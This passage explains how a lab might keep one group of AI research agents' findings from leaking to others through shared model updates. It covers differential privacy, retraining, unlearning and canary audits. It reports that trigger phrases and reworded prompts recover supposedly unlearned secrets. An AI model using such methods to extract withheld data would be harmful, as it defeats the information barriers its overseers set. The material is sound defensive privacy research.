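Guarantees for smaller units can work much better in practice than the worst case suggests. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in training data, each between 1 and 50 times. They trained adapters for four small models, then tested whether each model would produce a planted value when given the text before it. The private version had an ε of 5 for each training example. The table also shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

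| Model | Values extracted, ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise | MNLI accuracy, ordinary | MNLI accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 15.2% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.7% | 28.8% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.3% | 9.1% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 5.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

For a value that appeared 50 times, the general rule gives an ε of 250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Yet private training prevented every extraction in 9,600 tests, and ten more random attempts at each value also failed. Clipping alone was unreliable. On Llama, it kept extraction near zero for values that appeared up to ten times, but every value that appeared 50 times leaked.

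VaultGemma's developers originally trained it with differential privacy, but this didn't protect data used in later updates. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 45.8% of the values that had appeared 50 times.

Private training lowered VaultGemma's accuracy on MNLI so much that it did no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Larger models might lose less accuracy, and a better attack might extract something.

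In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training teaches facts at all. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places, with 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, not even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in total.

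They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. The model then wrote articles on the same topics, and software checked the claims. For articles about AI, 32.9% of claims were correct before the fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With private training, the figure was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. The privately trained models made things up in place of what they had failed to learn, rather than just leaving it out. An instance in A might similarly recommend a precise data mixture that no compartment had found.

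Private training did much better at improving general skills. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on maths problems, with an ε of 8 for each problem. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the software combined their gradients before clipping, because clipping each answer's gradient separately would have let one problem contribute eight times as much. Accuracy was 2.65 percentage points higher on one set of problems and 3.24 points higher on another than with private training that ignored the rewards. The model kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 45% on a test of common sense.

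A way of solving problems can show up in thousands of training examples, so no single example matters much, whereas a model can learn an invented capital city only from the examples that mention it. Private training might therefore help the laboratory's agents get better at research without learning each other's results. However, Zhao and colleagues protected individual problems, not whole compartments.

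The value of ε also doesn't fully determine how much leaks. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that models trained on the same data with the same guarantee could differ greatly in what they revealed, depending on settings such as the learning rate. Settings chosen to make the model most useful often made the leakage worse.

### Going back or retraining

Suppose the laboratory learns that the shared model picked up B's data mixture from Tuesday's update. The simplest remedy is to reload Monday's weights. If B's records first entered training on Tuesday, this removes their influence completely, but it also removes everything the model has learned from other sources since Monday's weights were saved.

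The laboratory can repeat the later updates without B's trajectories, but it also has to leave out anything that depends on them. An instance in A that ran on Wednesday's model might have used the 27.5% figure in its work, and training on that instance's trajectory would put the figure back into the weights. The laboratory also has to restore the training software to its earlier state, because common training methods keep running averages of past gradients.

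SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer reloads the copy saved just before that record's slice and retrains from there without the record. With ten equal shards, deleting one record means retraining at most a tenth of the system.

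This works less well for a finding that appears in 50 trajectories. If they were assigned to the ten shards at random, the chance that any given shard contains none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the laboratory would probably have to retrain all ten. Giving each compartment its own shard would solve this, and removing B's knowledge would then be much like removing a separate adapter. But each model would learn from less data, and the combined answers would still depend on B's records until somebody asked for their removal.

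### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge by adjusting the existing weights. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, so the model gets worse at predicting the text it should forget. Other methods also train the model on text it should keep, to limit damage to the rest of what it knows.

Che and colleagues tested two such methods on models with about 1.5 billion weights. They planted some secrets after ordinary text that introduced them, and others after an unrelated trigger phrase. They then ran the unlearning until the models passed a standard check for having forgotten both kinds. With one method, the rate at which the models produced secrets after the ordinary text fell from 92% to 2% on one model and from 83% to 12% on the other. But after the trigger phrase, the models still produced the other secrets in 81% and 100%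 of attempts.

The unlearning hadn't covered the documents with the trigger phrase, and the models had kept training on them as text worth preserving. Agents in B wouldn't normally plant triggers, but they would record the same setting in several places. If the laboratory unlearned the wording in a configuration file and tested only that wording, the model might still give the setting when asked about a weekly report.

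Side effects varied a lot. In one model, one method raised perplexity on the text the model was supposed to retain from 21.3 to 21.8, while the other raised it to 60.2.

Knowledge can also come back without a special phrase. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In the work it covers, forgotten material reappeared when people worded their prompts to get around the unlearning, or when developers later trained the model on related but harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) still finds existing methods fragile and identifies syntax as a hidden cause. If so, new text might revive a forgotten finding partly because its sentences are structured like the ones that taught the model the finding. Agents that write reports to a template produce a lot of text with the same sentence structure.

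*BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method and an experiment that retrained unlearned models on the data they were supposed to have forgotten. Both BLADE and a competing method did worse at forgetting afterwards. But a model that had never seen the data would also learn something from this training, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge had survived unlearning. A fairer test would check whether the unlearned model learns the facts faster than a model that never had them.

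*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that also process images, proposes separate tests of whether unlearning withstands hints in the prompt, retraining on data like the forgotten data, and retraining on different but related data. A laboratory that kept running nightly updates would be retraining its own model on different but related data, so it couldn't treat the unlearning as finished.

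### Planting fragments to test an update

A laboratory can test an update for leaks by adding invented findings to B's records. It might write 6,000 of them, each about an experiment that never happened, then put a random half into the training data and keep the rest out. After the update, it calculates a score for each:

score = log Pr(finding | new weights) − log Pr(finding | old weights)

If the planted findings score higher on average than the others, the model has picked up something from B's records. The laboratory can also give the model the start of each finding and see whether it supplies the rest. For a fair test, the laboratory should plant some findings repeatedly and in different words, as real ones would appear.

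Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google Research (2026) used this procedure in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* on Gemma models that they trained on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They had a model write the planted emails with its randomness turned up, which produced unusual but mostly readable text. They compared these emails with alternatives including random strings, real emails and a template filled with invented personal details.

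In one test with very little privacy noise, only the new kind of planted email revealed a worrying leak. An auditor using any of the older kinds would have found too little leakage to show that the training was unsafe. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) similarly found that better planted images could reveal several times as much leakage from image models as earlier designs.

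An audit can also miss a leak because its attack is too weak. *UniAud* (2025) cites audits that demonstrated an ε of only about 1.3 by querying a model, or 2.2 with access to its internals, when the guarantee for its training was 4. Some of the gap may exist because the guarantee overstates the possible leakage, but the laboratory can't tell how much. According to *Detectability without Interference* (2026), training many models with different planted examples gives a stronger test than training one, but takes more computation. Lin, Wang and Zhang also point out that auditors need to test details that appeared only in the model's input during training. In B's trajectories, the configuration file would be such an input.

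Different tests catch different leaks, and none of the audits that Che and colleagues tried found every leak they had planted. Noor and colleagues tested how well a value's exposure score predicted whether they could extract it. The prediction scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is another reason not to rely on a low exposure score.

An audit can raise false alarms too, if the planted findings are easy to guess. In one of Che and colleagues' tests, guessing from the context alone reproduced 32.1% of the most predictable planted strings. The laboratory can estimate the rate of such guesses from the findings it keeps out of training, because the model should guess those just as often.

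Mitchell and colleagues therefore describe a clean audit as necessary but often not sufficient. A leak is still possible even with a strong attack and realistic planted findings. If the laboratory plants 300 findings and extracts none, the true extraction rate for similar findings could still be about 1%, which would expose an average of about one of B's 100 settings.
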